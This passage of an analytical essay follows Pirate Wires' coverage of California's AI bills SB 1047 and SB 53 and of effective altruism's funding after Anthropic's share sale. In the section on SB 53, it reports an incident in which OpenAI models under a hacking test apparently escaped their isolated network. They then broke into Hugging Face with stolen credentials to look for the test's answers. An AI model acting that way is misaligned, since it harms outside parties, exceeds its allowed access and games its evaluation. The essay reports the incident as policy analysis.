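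As evidence of effective altruists' influence, Ball pointed to housing. Wiener had championed the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which wants cities to allow more building, since at least 2018. Open Philanthropy, an early funder of the movement, had given it about $5 million, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. This shows that Wiener and Open Philanthropy agreed about housing, but Ball gave no example of anyone using the connection to lobby Wiener about AI.

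Alexander wrote that someone had asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, who took it to heart. He also cited a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at gatherings in San Francisco where people discussed AI. So Ball was probably right that people in or near the movement had persuaded Wiener, but they seem to have done it directly, by talking to him about AI.

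In the essay's most serious argument, Ball predicted the "gradual death" of the most powerful open-source models. Developers who released a model could be liable for crimes that strangers committed with it, he argued, and state guidance would probably suit only closed models. He noted that CAIS had itself proposed strict rules for models trained with just 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. But he left out important limits on liability. Under the August text, developers were not liable if they had taken reasonable care or if their model had not materially helped the criminal.

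Brookings nonetheless concedes part of his case. People have removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well find it careless to release a dangerous model openly. But existing negligence law might have led to the same result. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, gave Goldman (2024) a more measured criticism in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. He supported the aim of making developers more accountable, but thought the drafters had overlooked models built by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

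### Who would have captured the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the businesses it is supposed to control. Many opponents thought SB 1047 would do this for the largest AI companies by burdening their smaller rivals. Google and Meta wrote letters against the bill, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports, and OpenAI also opposed it. Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener accepted some of its requests. A costly rule can still help a big company if it hurts competitors more, but SB 1047 exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training.

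Pirate Wires instead feared that AI safety advocates would capture the regulator. Ball wrote that people who help draft a law are often well placed for jobs enforcing it. The August amendments gave his argument some support, because they enlarged the supervisory board from five to nine members and called for more expertise in AI safety. They also required the state to write binding rules on auditors' independence, with penalties for auditors who knowingly misreported their findings. That would have addressed some of the danger Gorrell saw, though it did not cover companies that sold testing tools.

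### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting, according to FastDemocracy, and the Senate approved the amended version by more than three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

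Pirate Wires had complained for months that the bill did too much, and Newsom's stated reason for vetoing it was nearly the opposite. Alexander thought nobody really held the governor's view. He suspected that wealthy allies had influenced Newsom, such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021. Alexander offered no proof, but a major donor is more likely than a newsletter to influence a governor.

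There is also little evidence that Pirate Wires influenced the August amendments. The amendments addressed some of Friedman's complaints, but she had taken several of them from Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and the Context Fund, a policy group. Trade associations and investors were making the same points directly to legislators. The most important change, the limit on when the state could sue, came from Anthropic, according to Brookings. Pirate Wires may have helped spread the arguments among people in technology, but that would be hard to measure.

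### SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in

After the veto, Ball was much friendlier to the people he had called "structurally power-seeking" in Pirate Wires. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he described the AI safety movement as a long-term friend of technological progress and proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, moved partly in that direction. It drew on advice from experts Newsom had convened. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, it requires the largest companies to publish their safety plans and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it "watered-down". The bill left out the compulsory audits that much of the Gray Swan dispute had been about. Newsom signed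 it in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI in 2025, thought SB 53 was better than its predecessor, SB 1047, and credited the new bill's drafters with some restraint. In his Pirate Wires essay he had praised Washington as more sensible than Sacramento, but by 2026 he was critical of Washington too. When the White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model without a law authorising it, he called the result "informal" and "highly improvised" licensing, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

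Friedman had stressed in 2024 that nobody agreed on the "theoretical harm" models such as GPT-4 could do, and Ball had remarked that the world had yet to end. The idea that the dangers were hypothetical was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while it was testing how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and confined them to an isolated network. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting that network to the outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and got in partly by using stolen passwords or keys. Hugging Face, which counted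 more than 17,000 automated actions, detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

The break-in showed that a model can attack another company without anyone telling it to, which was one of the concerns behind SB 1047. It killed nobody and caused far less than $500 million in damage, so it does not show that the catastrophes described in the bill were likely. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, because that law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and exempts this kind of safety test. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, since its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Friedman had singled out that clause as too broad.

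Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a lesson closer to Ball's. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. OpenAI named its own closed models, so limits on open-source AI would not have prevented the attack. SB 1047's rules on testing and reporting also applied to closed models.

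## 2025 and 2026: AI scares and the money behind effective altruism

In December 2025 Solana looked back over the year and remarked that Pirate Wires was "sort of constantly correct about everything". His list of favourite articles, which Pirate Wires (2025) ran on 26 December, included nothing on AI safety groups. The only article about human extinction was one in which Katherine Dee interviewed leaders of efilism, an online subculture whose members think nobody should be alive because life is pain. The AI articles on the list dealt with more everyday complaints, and two had headlines saying the problem wasn't real.

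### Psychosis, water and slop

Blake Dodge wrote *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis Isn't Real* in response to a run of similar press stories, in which a sane person asks ChatGPT something like whether AI is sentient, the chatbot plays along, and the person ends up with delusions. Dodge objected that many of these people were already ill. That is a fair criticism of the stories, since a handful of cases can't show what caused an illness or how common it is. But it doesn't support Dodge's headline, because a chatbot that agrees with everything could still make an existing illness much worse. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That would be over half a million of its more than 800 million weekly users, though nobody knows how many would have been ill anyway.

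Solana seems to have taken part of the problem more seriously. In May 2025 he argued that most forecasts about AI were noise and that flattery by chatbots was the nearer danger. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. Flattery also supposedly feeds the delusions in the stories Dodge was disputing.

For *The Data Center Water Crisis Isn't Real*, Dodge and Harris Sockel drew on town documents and on research by Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington. They found that data centres use a few per cent as much water as golf courses or farms, and about as much as ordinary factories, while paying more in tax. These comparisons are good evidence against a national crisis, but they are less useful to a dry town deciding whether it can supply another large customer. They also leave out the water that power stations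 use to generate the electricity, which would change the results. Solana's summary of the article was more careful than its headline, calling the matter "Complicated and Not All Bad".

Solana was gloomier about what AI was doing to the internet. Pirate Wires' *Bad Ghibli* (2025) described the week ChatGPT users turned their family photographs into anime, and in "Slop World" he asked how much of what people see online is real. He blamed bot campaigns and secretly paid influencers as well as AI-generated content. He later felt vindicated when Twitter began showing where accounts were based, which exposed foreigners posing as Americans to attract attention. That supports his point about fakery, but people were impersonating Americans long before they could use chatbots to do it.

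Dodge also went to the Hill and Valley Forum, where technology executives meet politicians. Speakers argued that America had to beat China at AI, even if that meant selling national forests to power data centres. Dodge asked what good the industry could do besides crushing enemies. Solana accurately called this a "gentle critique", but the race with China is one of the main arguments against regulating AI, and many people who make that argument are the sort of readers Pirate Wires courts.

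### A grant and a guest essay

By July 2026 the outlet was writing about AI safety again. On 9 July it covered Anthropic's concern for the wellbeing of its Claude models. The next day Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment to Scale 'AI Safety'* (2026) reported a grant from Coefficient Giving to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Apart from the inverted commas around "AI Safety" in the headline, the tone was neutral. The article noted that the money was a donation rather than an investment, and about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. However, $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

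The tone changed on 30 July 2026, when Pirate Wires reprinted *Misanthropic Altruism*, a Compact essay by William Thibeau, who directs the American Military Project at the conservative Claremont Institute. In the Compact original, Thibeau accuses effective altruists of treating a parent's preference for her own child as an evolutionary defect. He writes that they believe every sentient being has the same moral claim on every other. He traces this belief to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people must prevent suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice, however far away the victim is. Thibeau also blames television, which brought distant suffering into American homes, and a post-war habit of treating national and religious loyalty as the root of fascism. In his view, the resulting movement reduces every good to a number and would end by "dissolving America in the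 name of humanity".

Thibeau's own summary of Singer weakens the charge. A duty to help strangers when it requires little sacrifice still allows a parent to love her daughter most, and most people who pay for malaria nets presumably love their own children more than strangers. His criticism is stronger against longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. Some longtermists count as many as 10^58 possible future beings, and a number that large can outweigh any duty to people alive now.

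Fear of AI doesn't depend on that sum, though. Thibeau quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal in Time that nations should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, as an example of the argument's "violent conclusion". Yudkowsky was describing how governments might enforce a treaty, and his reason was that AI would kill everyone alive. Thibeau also cites the Zizians, a cult that split from the same Bay Area scene and has been linked to six killings, but their crimes are poor evidence about the people they broke away from. Solana had already discussed AI safety and violence against technology leaders with the forecaster Nate Silver in April.

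Thibeau wants Congress to make the movement's grantmaking networks disclose their funding. He also wants the government to buy AI only from companies that reveal the instructions and values they train into their models, accept audits, and certify that the models will carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto". He thinks the government should favour models that anyone can download.

Pirate Wires had spent the summer of 2024 attacking SB 1047, which would have imposed similar duties on AI developers. Thibeau's rules would bind only companies that sell to the government, and publishing a guest essay doesn't commit the outlet to its position. Still, the essay fits poorly with Friedman's and Ball's complaints about that bill. In his list for 2025, Solana had boasted of being early to spot the split on the right between the technology industry and populists. Thibeau's essay comes from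 the populist side, though both sides could agree in disliking effective altruists.

### The employees' statement

Two weeks later, in *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, Pirate Wires (2026) turned from the movement's philosophy to its money. The article begins with a statement, signed in July by over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, urging the White House to slow their companies down. The writer concludes that these employees are scared of what they have built. The writer also argues that many of them are about to become very rich and will then probably "take matters into their own hands" by giving their money to effective altruist causes.

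The statement fits poorly with a story about self-interest. Employees who own shares in a company usually lose money if the government holds it back, so the people who signed were probably sincere, whether or not they were right. The signatories and the future donors are also not necessarily the same people, since someone can want AI development to slow down without belonging to the movement or planning to give money away. Sam Altman and Elon Musk are not followers of effective altruism, but by September both had called for slower development, as had Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, after AI agents hacked outside companies, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

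### Is it really $100 billion?

The article estimated that share sales by the two companies could release "well over $100 billion" for charity, about ten times what Andrew Carnegie gave. Later valuations support this estimate. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at $37.8 billion early in 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

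If the founders still owned the same fraction of the company, their pledges alone would have come to about $174 billion. Anthropic has since issued new shares, which reduces their fraction, but that fraction would have to shrink by more than two fifths to bring the total below $100 billion. This total excludes Anthropic's other employees and everyone at OpenAI. The share price fell below the offer price within a week of the sale and then recovered strongly, so any exact figure will soon be out of date.

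Getting the money to charities will take longer. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and people who expect the company to keep growing may prefer to hold their shares. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns charities that the average employee cannot sell until 180 days after the company goes public. For Anthropic, that means mid-May 2027.

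Charities may also struggle to spend the money. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, another post on the forum, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff could soon support about $50 billion of giving a year. That would raise total charitable giving in the United States by about 8%, and the post argues that too few good projects are ready to receive it. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion, The Next Web reported.

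Brian Mittendorf, a specialist in nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told Pirate Wires that donors would use this money differently from the fortunes of the past. The article contrasts it with gifts to universities and the arts, and with foundations such as Ford and Rockefeller. The contrast is probably right for AI safety, which hardly existed as a cause when those foundations began. But about half of Coefficient's 2026 giving is a one-off $1 billion for global health charities, which resembles the Rockefeller Foundation's heavy spending on fighting hookworm and yellow fever abroad.

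### Who advises the donors, and who pays the watchdogs

The "kingmakers" of the title are organisations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advise rich donors and could therefore direct far more money than they own. Coefficient wants this role. Transformer found it inviting donations from people looking to give more than $250,000 a year, and Coefficient has raised over $300 million from outside donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years.

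Effective altruists worry about this concentration too. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on their forum, compares Coefficient to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Charities that depend on one funder have good reason not to annoy it. The post finds the problem worst in fields such as farm animal welfare, where Coefficient is the main or only funder. AI safety groups can also seek money from Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several others, so the kingmaker charge is weaker in the field Pirate Wires cares about most.

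Coefficient Giving is also moving faster. It says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it has shortened its investigations of possible grants and encourages the groups it supports to think about spending more. It made most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks in 2026. Haste makes sense if AI is as dangerous as Coefficient believes, but quicker checks on bigger grants make expensive mistakes more likely.

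Pirate Wires feared that AI employees would use their wealth to restrain the industry. The sharpest worry among people sympathetic to AI safety is nearly the opposite, and TransformerVoiced it when it warned that the new money would come with a strong bias towards Anthropic. A research group whose donors hold Anthropic shares might hesitate to publish a damaging finding about Claude, or to support a law that would hurt the company, even if no one told it to keep quiet. Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to put outside researchers on a more even footing with the big AI companies, shows how hard this is to avoid. Its only funder so far relies mostly on Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor, though Resolution hopes to find other backers later.

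Politico had already reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had built a "sprawling web of AI influence" in Washington. One part was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. These fellowships were stronger evidence of political influence than a forecast of future donations, because the fellows were already at work.

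Readers of such reporting agreed that the effective altruism network was large and well funded, which is true, but disagreed about whose interests it served. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), which reposted Politico's story, argued that the network existed to protect the profits of established AI companies and their investors. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the right-wing campaign group Bull Moose Project, describes it as a machine for left-wing causes and for regulation aimed at the Trump administration. It calculates that 99.8% of the donors' $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. Thibeau thinks the network's purpose is to put humanity ahead of America.

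Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has responded to some of this criticism. In an interview with Semafor, he conceded that the name "effective altruism" has "a lot of baggage at this point", but defended the aim of doing as much good as possible. When the interviewer raised the criticism that this kind of giving neglects the American institutions that made the fortunes possible, he replied that the United States matters. He had already debated the question on 9 July with Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who writes about philanthropy and democracy. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records their discussion, held before an audience that included AI company employees.

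Anthropic's leaders have mostly responded by distancing the company and themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that it was "not a theme of the organization". Some effective altruists found this hard to believe. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a forum post, points out that Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, the former Open Philanthropy leader, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Thibeau went too far in writing that the company was founded on the movement's principles, but his claim had more basis than the leaders' remarks suggest.

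Some people outside the right also disliked the new fortunes. The day after Anthropic's share sale, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that Wall Street was making "some very weird people" very wealthy. His newsletter, Hard Reset, is critical of the big technology companies.

### The memos about Dario Amodei

In September 2026, some of the same criticisms appeared in a memo circulating in the White House, which Curi and Caputo obtained. A political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote it. The memo called effective altruism a cultish fringe and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who built its network. It accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It also listed abortion and veganism among the movement's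 wrongs, though it didn't directly tie them to Amodei.

A second hostile document appeared a few days later, just before Amodei was due to have dinner with Trump. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reported that its origin was unclear. This one focused on loyalty, accusing Amodei of a long record of attacking Trump and citing Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon as proof that he didn't trust the president. It imitated Trump's writing style, answering Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs with "WRONG!"

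The first memo resembles two essays that Pirate Wires had published, Solana's from 2023, which talked of a doomsday cult, and Thibeau's from July. Solana has boasted that the administration is full of Pirate Wires readers, so the adviser could easily have seen them. But many other people had made these criticisms, and Compact had published Thibeau's essay first. There is no evidence that Pirate Wires was involved in either document. The campaign also threatened Founders Fund's investment in Anthropic, one of its largest, shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public.

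The dinner went ahead on 27 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Let's go and let's win* that hours earlier Trump had given his own view of AI: "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win.'"
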